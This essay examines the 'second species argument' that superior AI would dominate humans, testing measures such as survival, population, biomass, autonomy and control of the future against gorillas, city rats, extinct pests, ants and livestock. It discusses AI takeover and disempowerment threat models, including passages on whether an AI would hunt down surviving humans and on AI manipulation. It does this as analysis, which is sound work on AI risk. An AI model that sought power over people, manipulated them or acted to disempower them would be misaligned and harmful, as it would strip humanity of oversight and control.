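# What counts as a species prevailing under a more capable agent

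## What it means to say that a more capable species prevails

The second species argument holds that humans came to dominate other species through superior abilities, so artificial intelligence (AI) with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate humans. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered versions of it since at least 2014. People on both sides of the dispute often cite particular animals, noting that gorillas are endangered, rats thrive, and chickens outnumber people.

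All of that is true, but it does not support a single forecast. Gorillas' endangered status concerns whether they will survive as a species, while a count of chickens measures only how many there are and leaves out who decides when they die. Anyone asking what usually happens to a species that lives alongside a more capable one must first settle what counts as that species doing well or badly.

A more capable agent is a species or system that can usually get its way when its aims conflict with another's. Humans are more capable than most large animals in this sense, and the worry is that a future AI would be more capable than humans. This is different from being cleverer, though people who argue from the example of animals often treat the two as the same.

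### The argument and its versions

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set the argument out in four steps for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In paraphrase:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. So if another "species" turns up with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
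3. AI will in effect be a species of that kind.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

In this argument, animals are evidence about the cause of dominance. They also illustrate life under a dominant species, since the newcomer is supposed to prevail "in the same way".

One objection on Grace and Young's list is that perhaps no individual human is clever enough to dominate anything, and humans prevail because they can talk, keep records and inherit tools. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This seems right as history, but it offers limited comfort because, as Carlsmith points out, AI systems could also form groups and build technology.

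AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a sister page on the project's wiki, is more definite about what dominance consists of. It states that when humans and other animals want the same land, human desires tend to prevail. It concludes that humans would lose control over the future, and that the future would lose most of its value. Losing disputes isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a species could lose every dispute it got into and still decide most of what happens to it if disputes were rare. The argument also needs the premise that the aims of AI would clash with human aims often, and over things that matter.

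The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), who gave the argument its name, does include goals in *AGI safety from first principles*. He defends four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want and trade off against human goals; and the development of such AIs would lead to them "gaining control of humanity's future". In his conclusion, Ngo reports being most confident that superintelligent AIs will come and least confident that they will pursue long-term, large-scale goals. This is awkward for the four-step version, which does not mention goals. Ngo also remarks that human success depended on a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as on intelligence. A machine might be intelligent without having that drive.

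The earlier versions describe the outcome in other words. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and "the fate of our species" would likewise come to depend on what the machine does. Fate in this sense concerns who decides and leaves open what they decide. Gorillas depend on humans whether humans shelter them in a sanctuary or hunt them. Oxford University Press's own text for the book separates the two questions, treating "whether humanity would even survive" as one of the things that would depend on the machine's goals.

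In a 2015 talk excerpted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, had not flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. Bostrom could use both species as examples, even though chimpanzees survive and Neanderthals are extinct, because neither was able to stop humans. His comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the less capable species survives.

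Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls his version of the question the gorilla problem. In his 2019 book, he asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines of much greater intelligence. Autonomy doesn't require supremacy, since most countries govern themselves without being anywhere near the most powerful on Earth. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses neither word and frames the problem in terms of power. Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that because they will build systems with superhuman intelligence, they face the problem of "retaining power, forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, and traces the worry to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said he expected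 machines to take control at some stage.

Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger, and that chimpanzees, given the choice, should therefore have been careful about building humans. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits. More important in his view, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI.

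Carlsmith's own six-premise argument, which does not rely on a comparison with animals, separates the claim that humans will lose control from the claim that losing it will be bad. Its fifth premise is that power-seeking by AI systems will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and its sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. Three years later, in the opening essay of a series on "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Carlsmith reduced the second species argument to a single premise, that such systems would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". This version gives no measure of prevailing. The closest it comes is a description, a few lines later, of the newcomers as agents "in whose power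 you might find yourself helpless".

### What "dominate" can mean

Some writers take prevailing to mean holding the top rank. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, because only one can have what it wants. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, also treats prevailing as a rank, saying that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet and that people should consider what it will be like when they no longer hold the title. Only one species can hold the top rank at a time, but many can survive and be numerous. Ants, for example, are abundant though they have never been dominant in Altman's sense.

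When people say that a more capable species prevails, some mean that the less capable one goes extinct, and others mean that it is left helpless. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers behind each. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. In another 6 chains from 4 speakers, the gap in intelligence leaves humans unable to control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable AI. Both groups are pessimistic, but the first would need examples of extinct species to support its view, while a living species that cannot resist is enough to support the second.

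### Five measures

Survival is the simplest measure. A species survives if it has living members, so the answer at a stated date is yes or no. Chimpanzees survive today, but Neanderthals do not. The measure ignores population size, so a species with forty members counts as surviving just as one with forty billion does.

Population size is the number of living individuals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives a human population of perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago and over eight billion now.

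Biomass is the total mass of a species' living members. Researchers state it as live weight, dry weight or carbon, so a figure needs to specify which. Biomass can rank species differently from a headcount. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined measurements from around 500 sites to estimate how many insects, mites and similar animals live on land. Mites and springtails make up about 95% of these animals in the soil by number, but termites and ants, which are among the remaining 5%, account for about 40% and 10% of the dry mass.

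Autonomy means that the members of a species live by their own choices, and people use the word in two senses. In the first, which this report calls self-direction, no one actually directs them. In the second, which philosophers call non-domination, no one has the power to direct them at will. An orangutan that picks its own fruit and nests where it likes in a forest reserve has self-direction, but it lacks non-domination because the people who run the reserve could move it tomorrow.

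A species controls the future to the extent that its own choices determine what happens to it, and to the world, in the long run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having largely been "in the driver's seat", setting its goals and achieving them. Humans could give up this control without being conquered. The paper warns that some "AI successionists" are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it, and that such an ideology might persuade people to hand goal-setting over to AIs.

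An extinct species scores nothing on any of these measures, which is why Klotz calls persistence the precondition for all the others. But a species can survive in great numbers and have no say in anything. Russell describes one such future for humans, a race of "lotus eaters" who grow feebler as machines take over the management of civilization. The machines need not be hostile. They might even offer to stand back so that people keep their vigor, but exertion is tiring, and people may prefer to design machines that are a little more helpful. Everyone in this future is alive, the population could well be growing, and people may still make everyday choices. Of the measures above, the lotus eaters fail only one, because they can no longer decide where their civilization is heading.

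### Elephants, beetles and colonies

With the measures in hand, two of the counterarguments on Grace and Young's list become easier to assess.

Grace and Young note that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated them. The wiki page version uses moths instead of beetles, and the doubt there is whether elephants have dominated them "in any sense". This doubt holds up fairly well across the different senses of domination. Beetles survive as surely as elephants do, and there are far more of them. Elephants do not direct the lives of beetles and could not if they tried, and neither animal determines what happens to the other in the long run. The objection therefore does not depend on a convenient choice of measure, which counts in its favor.

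The elephant example weakens the link between intelligence and dominance. An elephant is cleverer than a beetle but cannot keep beetles off ground it wants for itself, so it is not a more capable agent towards them. Carlsmith's chimpanzees and mice are the same kind of case. Neither pair is evidence about how a species fares when a more capable agent does exist. A defender of the argument can also reply that elephants have the wrong kind of advantage, or too small a one. That reply is fair, but the defender must then specify which abilities matter. "Cognitive abilities" is too broad because, as AI Impacts observes, a calculator is better at sums than every human but does not dominate anyone. Grace and Young's four-step version mentions coordination as well as cognition, which is probably an improvement.

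The other counterargument is that differences in capability need not lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today but do not wipe them out, and most colonized countries eventually gained independence. The first half of this counterargument measures survival, and a colony can survive without being free. The example is therefore relevant to the claim that AI would exterminate humans. But the four-step argument concludes that AI will dominate humans, and the example is almost no objection to that, because in it the strong still control the weak.

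The remark about independence, by contrast, challenges the idea that a loss of autonomy and control over the future is permanent. Disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument has to be lasting, so this half of the counterargument deserves more attention than the half about wiping out. How far this objection applies to AI is doubtful. Colonizers and colonized were both human, so the weaker side could learn and use whatever the stronger side knew. Gorillas have not been able to do this with humans, and the dispute is over whether humans could do it with an AI that thinks better than they do.

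### How a species fares and how its members feel

None of the five measures tracks how well the individual animals live. Grace and Young include a 1938 photograph of rabbits in Australia, with a caption explaining that the rabbits bred until the government stepped in, "contrary to rabbit welfare". They use it to illustrate how competition can produce results that no member of a group would choose. The example also shows how headcounts can mislead, because the species scored higher on population size and biomass as the rabbits multiplied, while the individual rabbits were, on this account, worse off for it.

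A species can also be dying out while its last few members are well fed and at ease in a zoo. Autonomy is the most closely tied to welfare, since most animals presumably do better when they can act as they like, but an animal that lives entirely by its own choices can still starve. Control over the future doesn't guarantee welfare either, because a species in full control might choose badly. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always appropriate or good for humans to keep power; his concern is disempowerment that AI systems impose.

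Whether a species prevails is a separate question from the welfare of its members, since only the members can feel anything. Welfare has its own evidence, and people dispute which creatures can suffer and how much. Klotz similarly distinguishes survival value, which is what a trait contributes to the persistence of a species, from moral value, and he complains that people who discuss intelligence keep confusing the two. The wiki version of the second species argument moves from survival to moral value when it concludes that the future would lose most of its value. The comparison with animals might show that humans would lose control, but it cannot show by itself how bad the result would be.

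### Success and dominance in biology

Biologists faced the same confusion over these words long before anyone applied them to AI. *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (Edward O. Wilson, 1990), a study of the social insects, defines success as the evolutionary longevity of a clade (a species and its descendants) and dominance as the abundance of a clade that controls the appropriation of biomass and energy, which is roughly how much of the living matter and food in a place passes through its members.

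Ants do well on both. Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008), an item on a later book by Bert Hölldobler and Wilson, reports their view that social insect colonies have been dominant in most land habitats for at least 50 million years. According to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 1*, ants and termites together make up about a third of all animal biomass in the unflooded rain forest of the Amazon, where a hectare of soil holds more than 8 million ants. These local figures can't be scaled up to the whole planet. Worldwide, Rosenberg and colleagues put ants at only about a tenth of the dry mass of soil arthropods, though that is still a lot for a single family of insects. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, find it surprising that the number of ants is still so uncertain.

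Wilson called ants and other insects "the little things that run the world", but ants influence the world without controlling its future. Millions of foraging colonies move food and energy from place to place, and the condition of the whole forest depends on them. A species controls the future only if its choices settle the outcome, and ants make no choices about outcomes on that scale. No ant or colony has any idea of what the forest should be like in a hundred years, or would forage differently if the forest were heading somewhere else. Their influence is also fragile in a way that Wilson's definitions do not account for, because if people decide to clear the forest, the ants' role there gives them no way to object.

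Wilson's "success" is also hard to apply to humans because it describes clades rather than single species. Many ant species could disappear while ants as a group went on succeeding. Klotz, who also favors persistence as a measure, runs into this problem when he compares the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* with more than 450 million years for horseshoe crabs, a ratio of about 1,500. The comparison is bound to favor horseshoe crabs, because they are a group of related genera and humans are one species.

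Klotz still has a good reason for choosing persistence. He argues that people who ask which species is most successful tend to pick technology or control of the environment as the test, which makes humans the winners. He wants a measure that does not favor clever animals from the start, and he lists geographic range, biomass, the number of species in a clade and ecological impact as alternatives. That aim is sensible for ranking the strategies that evolution has produced, but less useful for judging the second species argument, because Russell and Ngo fear losing exactly what clever animals have and horseshoe crabs lack. Humans have a short record on Wilson's measure of success, but they do very well on his measure of dominance, at least if one counts their livestock. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all land arthropods have a dry mass of about 300 million tons, similar to that of people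 and their farm animals. Neither measure reflects humans' ability, which ants lack, to discuss together what to do with the Amazon.

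## Survival, and the argument from thriving pests

Survival is the measure most people have in mind when they hear that AI could end humanity. Even this measure, which looks like the easiest of the five to apply, requires rules for deciding when the last member of a species has died, because biologists cannot search everywhere it might live.

Most of them use the rules of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species. Under the Red List criteria in IUCN (2012), a species is extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Assessors may presume this once thorough surveys of everywhere the species used to live, at the right seasons and times of day, have found none. Extinctions therefore tend to be recorded late, as IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, points out. IPBES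 also distinguishes between a species disappearing from one locality, from a whole country or continent, and from the world. This matters for pests, because people have often driven a pest out of a region while the species survived elsewhere.

The IUCN has a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, for species whose members live only in captivity, in cultivation, or in populations well outside their old range. These species still count as surviving if survival is a yes-or-no measure.

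### What "surviving" can hide

Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Extinct in the Wild*, looked for every species that had depended entirely on human care at some point since 1950, and found 95. By 2022, 12 of them had wild populations again, 11 had died out, and 72 were still living only in places such as zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens and seed banks. The European bison is one of the 12, and IUCN no longer counts it as threatened. The Socorro dove is one of the 72. In 1925 collectors took 17 of these birds from a Pacific island to an aviary in California, and nobody has seen one on the island since 1972. The descendants of those 17 birds have lived in captivity for about 37 generations.

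Many of these species barely survive. Smith and colleagues found population figures for 30 of the animal species. Half had fewer than 500 individuals, and only six had more than 1,500. At least seven of the plant species each descend from a single plant. The Red List does not distinguish the secure species from the precarious ones, because it assesses only wild populations and these species have none.

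Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of Central Asia, nearly died out in captivity. According to *An Update on Status and Conservation of the Przewalski's Horse*, Western demand for captive animals was one cause of its disappearance from the wild. After the Second World War, only 31 were left in Western zoos and animal parks, and only nine of those could breed. Zoos exchanged horses to limit inbreeding, and by the 1990s the studbook had recorded more than 1,500. The horse counted as a surviving species throughout this period, even when its future depended on nine animals.

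A species reduced to a small remnant in the wild has also survived. The IUCN classes a species as Endangered if it has fewer than 250 mature individuals, and as Critically Endangered if it has fewer than 50, on that ground alone. If an AI left only 200 people of childbearing age alive on a remote island, humanity would have survived too.

A tiny population isn't bound to die out soon. *Inevitable fates?* follows species that had fallen to very small numbers and finds that many went on recovering for decades, in several cases for more than 50 years. It also cites recent assessments of the Hainan gibbon, with 45 individuals, and the vaquita, a small porpoise, with 10. Neither assessment found substantial harm from inbreeding. These results are less helpful for judging survival over centuries. Other researchers put the minimum safe population for that in the thousands, and the paper does not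 contradict them. People were also looking after the species it follows, while a human remnant would have to manage alone unless the AI protected it.

Some species look fairly safe only because people keep protecting them. IUCN applies its criteria whatever the level of conservation action, so a listing does not show how much of a species' safety depends on that action. IUCN's additional assessment, the Green Status, is meant to fill this gap. One of its scores, conservation dependence, forecasts what would happen over the next ten years if current conservation work stopped, as explained in *IUCN Red List*, a page from the Greek government agency NECCA. Grace, Milner-Gulland and colleagues tried a draft of the scheme on 181 species in *Testing a global standard for quantifying species recovery and assessing conservation impact*. Some species at lower risk of extinction were farther from recovery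 than others at higher risk, which is good evidence that survival and recovery differ.

Outside help can also stop. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* warns that donors may turn to other priorities once a species moves to a safer category, and that its numbers may then collapse. Some conservationists call a species "conservation reliant" if it needs constant human intervention, perhaps indefinitely, to avoid extinction. *Human‐mediated evolution in a threatened species?*, a study of salmon in the Snake River, mentions this label and notes that humans have also shaped the evolution of rats and cockroaches, which are abundant and live alongside people. Rats and cockroaches survive without deliberate human help, even though people try to kill them.

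### The argument from pests

People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, cockroaches and mosquitoes, at least where people live. Humans are far more intelligent than these animals and have poisons, traps and professional exterminators, but the animals are still there. So a species will not necessarily disappear just because a much more intelligent one wants to be rid of it.

This argument is stronger than it may sound. Pests are evidence about what happens when the more intelligent party is hostile, which is the case that frightens people most, while gorillas are evidence only about what happens to a species that is in the way, since people never set out to exterminate them. Rats also survive without understanding the campaign against them, whereas humans could understand a campaign by an AI, hide on purpose, warn one another and fight back. If rats can survive human hostility, humans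 ought to have better prospects against an AI with a comparable advantage.

By the standard used for elephants and beetles, humans may not be the more capable agent in relation to city rats. People can kill any rat they catch, but they do not get a city without rats when they want one. The pest argument is strongest here because it shows that the cleverer side can fail to get its way even in a contest it cares about winning.

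### Rats in sixteen cities

Until recently, there was little evidence that city rats were thriving, because cities seldom count them. Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming*, used public complaints and municipal inspection records instead. They looked for records from the 200 largest cities in the United States, discarded those with long gaps, changes in reporting method or a single category for all pests, and added three cities from other countries. The final sample was 16 cities, each with 7 to 17 years of monthly reports.

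Reports of rats rose significantly in 11 of the 16 cities. The strongest upward trends were in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. Reports fell in New Orleans, Louisville and Tokyo and showed no significant trend in Dallas or St. Louis.

The statistical test behind these results, the Mann-Kendall test, compares each month's reports with those of every later month and checks how often the later number is higher. The resulting score measures how consistently reports rose, not how much they rose. Washington's score was three times Boston's, but that does not mean Washington gained three times as many rats.

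Studies in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities found that complaints about rats matched trapping estimates fairly closely. Richardson and colleagues argue that differences in who complains matter little when one adds up a city's reports and looks only at the change over years. This works for differences between neighborhoods, but less well if residents in general have become readier to complain as they got used to the reporting systems. The rise in rats is probably real, since it appears in so many cities, but its size is uncertain.

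Upward trends tended to be stronger in cities that had warmed more, had less vegetation or had denser human populations. A model with five factors accounted for 66% of the variation between cities. Warming contributed about 41% of the explained variation, vegetation 34% and population density 19%. These are correlations across only 16 cities, none of them in the tropics. The study could not establish whether warmth helps rats by keeping more of them alive, letting them breed more or giving them longer to forage.

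A city's economic output per head made almost no difference to how well it controlled its rats. This result matters most for the pest argument, because richer cities should have done better if resources decided the contest. More poison did not help much either. New York used far more of it in 2019 than in 2014, yet rat sightings rose throughout that period. An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced the number of rats.

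Other methods, which make a city a worse place for rats to live, look more promising. New Orleans, which had the steepest decline, sends staff out to look for rats before anyone complains and teaches residents how to keep them away. Tokyo has high standards of public hygiene, and its residents post pictures of dirty places online. In late 2023 and early 2024, New York began requiring buildings in some neighborhoods to put their garbage in containers instead of leaving bags on the sidewalk, and complaints there may have fallen, according to early figures. Richardson and colleagues still think it unlikely that most cities will ever eradicate their rats, and they recommend reducing numbers to a level that residents will tolerate.

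### Pests that people have beaten

Rats do much worse on islands. Since the 1960s conservationists have cleared them from hundreds of islands, usually by spreading poisoned bait everywhere a rat might live. The great majority of attempts have succeeded. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopter crews dropped bait zone by zone between 2011 and 2015, with glaciers separating the zones. A survey announced in 2018 found no rats.

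These were the same kinds of rats that live in cities, but water surrounds an island, so no new rats wander in from the next district. Few people live on most of these islands, so hardly anyone objects to the poison or leaves out garbage. City rats therefore survive less because of their own abilities than because the city feeds and shelters them and limits what people are willing to do to get rid of them. Anyone who cites rats as proof that a cleverer species can't exterminate a less clever one has to explain why humans would be in the position of New York's rats rather than South Georgia's.

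The New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, mostly cattle and occasionally people, is harder to classify. From the 1950s, American scientists bred these flies in huge numbers, sterilized them with radiation and released them. A female screwworm usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The campaign cleared the United States, then Mexico and Central America. By 2006 it had pushed the fly back to eastern Panama, where regular releases of sterile flies formed a barrier against its return. From 2023 the fly spread past this barrier and north through Central America, and by the end of 2024 it was back in Mexico.

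Human intelligence clearly mattered here. Ranchers had treated screwworm infestations one wound at a time, whereas the scientists found a weakness in how the fly breeds and exploited it. But their success lasted only as long as people kept up the control effort, and the species as a whole was never in danger because it survived in South America and parts of the Caribbean.

The Rocky Mountain locust is extinct. In the 1870s its swarms stripped farms across the Great Plains, and farmers' efforts to kill it made little difference. Yet it was gone within about thirty years, and collectors caught the last known living specimens in 1902. The leading explanation is that between outbreaks the locusts retreated to river valleys in the Rockies to lay their eggs, and settlers plowed, irrigated and grazed those valleys without knowing they were destroying the locust's breeding grounds.

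The locust had the numbers, breeding rate and mobility that people cite to explain why pests endure. It survived attempts to kill it, then died out as a side effect of farming. A species can evidently survive a more capable agent's hostility and still be wiped out by the agent's other projects. This is a serious gap in the pest argument, because many people who worry about AI expect humans to be in the way of its aims, not that it will hate them.

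### Whether the same things would protect humans

Pests survive for several reasons, and some carry over to humans much better than others.

Wiping out a pest often costs more than people are willing to spend. Richardson and colleagues quote estimates that rats do $27 billion of damage a year in the United States, and that the world spends about $500 million a year on controlling them. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but spending less than 2% of one country's losses is far from an all-out effort. Coordination is part of the problem, because the damage is spread over millions of households and businesses, none of which could clear a city alone. Rats from a neglected neighborhood will also move into one that has just poisoned its own.

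An AI might likewise decide that tracking down every last human was not worth the trouble. Rival AI systems might also fail to coordinate, as landlords do, although copies of a single system would presumably find it easier. This reason seems the most likely to hold for humans, but it protects stragglers far more than cities and farms. It also depends on humans being as harmless to the AI as rats are to people. People who had built one AI could build a rival to it and might be able to switch it off, while rats pose no such threat to people, so an AI might have far more to gain from getting rid of humans than anyone has from getting rid of rats.

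Rats also replace their losses quickly. A female can breed within a few months of birth and have several litters a year, so a colony that loses most of its members may recover within a year or so. Women usually have one child at a time, and that child takes well over a decade to reach childbearing age. If nine people in ten died and the survivors then multiplied at 3% a year, which is very fast for humans, the population would take nearly 80 years to recover, and a second blow in that time would hit it while it was still reduced.

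Humans are also poor at hiding. They are large and warm, they need a lot of food, and most of them depend on farms that are visible from the air. But they can plan, so they can store food, move at night and find out what the searchers are looking for. This might save some people for a long time, and it is humans' one clear advantage over rats. It is less clear how much it helps against a searcher that plans better than they do.

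Mosquitoes have a different kind of protection, which will last only until somebody finds a practical way to kill every member of a species across a continent. One candidate is a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), an article in *Science* by Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues, examines the ethics of using such methods against a mosquito that carries malaria, the screwworm, and invasive rodents. It concludes that deliberately exterminating a species could be acceptable, but only very rarely.

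If gene drives work, some pests will survive because people have scruples about exterminating them. Those pests will then be more like conservation-reliant species, whose survival also depends on human choices. Humans could be in the same position if an AI had the means to exterminate them and decided against it. If the AI lacked the means, that would be weak protection, because the AI in the second species argument can invent things people cannot.

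These reasons suggest that an AI that wanted humans gone might well leave some alive, because the last few would be hard to find and not worth the search. People who find the example of rats comforting are probably picturing a better outcome than a few scattered survivors.

### Species that stopped being pests

The examples are also biased toward survivors. A pest, in the ordinary sense, is a species that lives on human land or resources although people try to suppress it. A species that disappears under that pressure stops being a pest. Pests therefore withstand suppression almost by definition, and we can learn very little from a list of them about how likely a species is to survive it.

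A modern list of pests makes pests look tougher than they were, because it leaves out extinct animals that a list made in 1870 would have included. The Rocky Mountain locust was among the worst agricultural pests in North America, and it is now extinct. Tasmanian farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing their sheep, and the government paid bounties for dead ones. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. American farmers shot Carolina parakeets for raiding their orchards, and that bird is extinct too, though shooting was probably only one of the causes.

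The same thing happens on a smaller scale with rodents. City rats are famous because they do well. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained population decline of rodents is linked to accelerated climate warming*, analyzed records of 115 rodent populations in China, each covering between 20 and 33 years from 1980 onwards. They found that 54 were declining, and linked the declines to human disturbance as well as warming. In the cities that Richardson and colleagues studied, by contrast, warming was associated with more rats. A few kinds of rodent happen to do well in the surroundings that humans create, but many others do badly, so the success of city rats doesn't show that rodents as a whole have beaten humans.

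A fair test would take every species that people have tried to suppress, or whose land they have taken, and measure the share that survives. That share will be lower than the share among animals that people still call pests.

### Three routes to extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded that year with *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They take the risk to be that a superintelligent AI kills off the human species, and they argue that this is very unlikely.

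Richards and colleagues begin by rejecting the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. Late in the Devonian period, several hundred million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues are right that intelligence did not decide the outcome. But the example shows only that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, not whether great intelligence makes extinctions more likely. It is also a rather odd reassurance, because the victims did nothing to provoke the plants and could do nothing to stop them.

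According to the essay, one species causes another's extinction in one of three ways: it competes with the other for resources, hunts or over-consumes it, or alters the climate or its habitat until it can no longer live there. The essay argues that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". AI is not a competitor, because people supply its energy, chips and raw materials. It cannot physically hunt anyone. Its carbon emissions are small compared with those of industry, and people decide how many data centers to build.

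Much depends on the words "as it stands". Richards and colleagues accept that if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without people, a superintelligent AI might conclude that humans were a drain on resources. They also accept that an AI with control over weapons of mass destruction could kill great numbers of people. But they argue that such a situation is a long way off, that robots are improving more slowly than software, and that each major step is a "checkpoint" at which people can intervene. They may be right, but we can't tell from the history of extinctions, because it depends on whether people will notice the checkpoints and agree to stop at them, when each step towards automation will probably be profitable for whoever takes it.

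The essay also compares worry about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem, and Richards and colleagues think this distorts priorities. Their complaint is fair against anyone who reasons that way. Using survival as the measure encourages such reasoning, because it counts nothing short of extinction as a loss.

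The essay doesn't address how humans would fare on the other measures. Its most original claim is that a superintelligent AI would recognize its dependence on people and try to preserve them, since humans are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. The essay predicts that mutualism, a relationship in which both sides benefit, is far more likely than competition. But although people need plants and keep vast numbers of them alive, they also decide which ones grow where and which forests to cut down. An AI that needed human workers would have as much reason to make sure they kept working as to keep them alive.

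Manipulation raises a similar difficulty. In response to the objection that an AI might persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it, the essay recommends teaching the public to recognize manipulation, as companies teach their staff about fraudulent emails. It adds that manipulative AI could damage democracy, and that such harms may not be existential but are bad enough. In Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, a permanent loss of human power is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Someone could accept everything Richards and colleagues say about the three routes and still expect the outcome Carlsmith fears.

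### Whether ants are doing fine

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. Ants could do many jobs that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Even just being able to tell the ants in a kitchen to leave or be killed would make both sides better off. People often cite the lack of trade with ants when someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, but AI systems and humans can talk to each other, so they would not face the same obstacle. Grace concedes that humans might eventually have less to offer an AI than ants could offer people.

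Readers of the post also argued about whether ants are "doing just fine" under humans. One said that they were, and that human civilization had hardly threatened them. Another answered that nobody knows. Insects in general seem to be declining, the data are poor, and scientists who had just estimated the world's ant population admitted they had no idea whether it was falling.

The first reader agreed that the information was poor but was not persuaded, noting that the ants in a yard in northern Virginia had held steady for thirty years and that biologists name many more new species each year than go extinct. Both points are weak evidence. One yard is a small sample, and naming a species doesn't add to the number alive, since the species usually existed already.

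The second reader's reply did not depend on the figures. Even if new species replace those that humans destroy, this does not help the species destroyed, and humans would be among them if an AI treated people as people have treated other animals. Wilson's measure of success had the same problem, because ants are a group of more than 14,000 named species and humans are only one. The reader also mentioned a future in which some humans barely survive in a bunker. The species would still be alive, but the reader counted this as a loss of nearly everything the future might have held for humanity.

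## Population size and biomass, and the argument from domesticated animals

Unlike survival, population size and biomass distinguish a few people in a bunker from a world of eight billion. Some of the animals most completely under human control do very well on both measures. Chickens, cattle and pigs don't prevail in conflicts with the people who keep them, yet there are far more of them than there would be without people. Perhaps humans could also live in large and even growing numbers under a more capable AI. How reassuring that is depends on how such numbers arise and how long they last.

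### Weighing a species

To estimate biomass, researchers multiply the number of animals by their average weight. Where the animals in a group differ a lot in size, they do this for each species or region separately and add up the results:

biomass = (N₁ × m₁) + (N₂ × m₂) + …

Here N₁ is the number of animals in one subgroup and m₁ is their mean body mass.

Human biomass is the easiest to estimate because governments count people. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) multiplies the 2021 world population of 7.95 billion by 50 kilograms per person, an average that is light for an adult because it includes children. This gives 398 million tons of live weight, which includes water. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be about 410 million tons.

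Cattle make up 38% of the same article's mammal total of about 1.1 billion tons, or roughly 420 million tons. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts around 1.5 billion cattle, so the average animal weighs about 280 kilograms. A grown dairy cow in Europe weighs twice that, but the world's herd includes calves and many small breeds.

About 27.6 billion chickens are alive at any one time, according to FAO data cited by Sentient Media, a news outlet on animals and farming. Our World in Data estimates the total weight of all poultry at around 30 million tons, or a little over a kilogram per bird. That total includes ducks and turkeys, so chickens alone account for somewhat less.

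*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tons of carbon. Their live weight is much greater, because most of an animal's body is water and carbon is only about half of what remains. Our World in Data divides live weight by six to get carbon. That factor is only roughly right for ants, but it would put their live weight at about 74 million tons.

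| | Individuals | Mean live weight | Total live weight (million tons) | Total carbon (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants, all species | 20 quadrillion | about 4 mg | about 74 | 12.3 |
| Chickens | 27.6 billion | about 1.1 kg | about 30 | about 5 |
| Humans | 7.95 billion | 50 kg | 398 | about 66 |
| Cattle | about 1.5 billion | about 280 kg | about 420 | about 70 |

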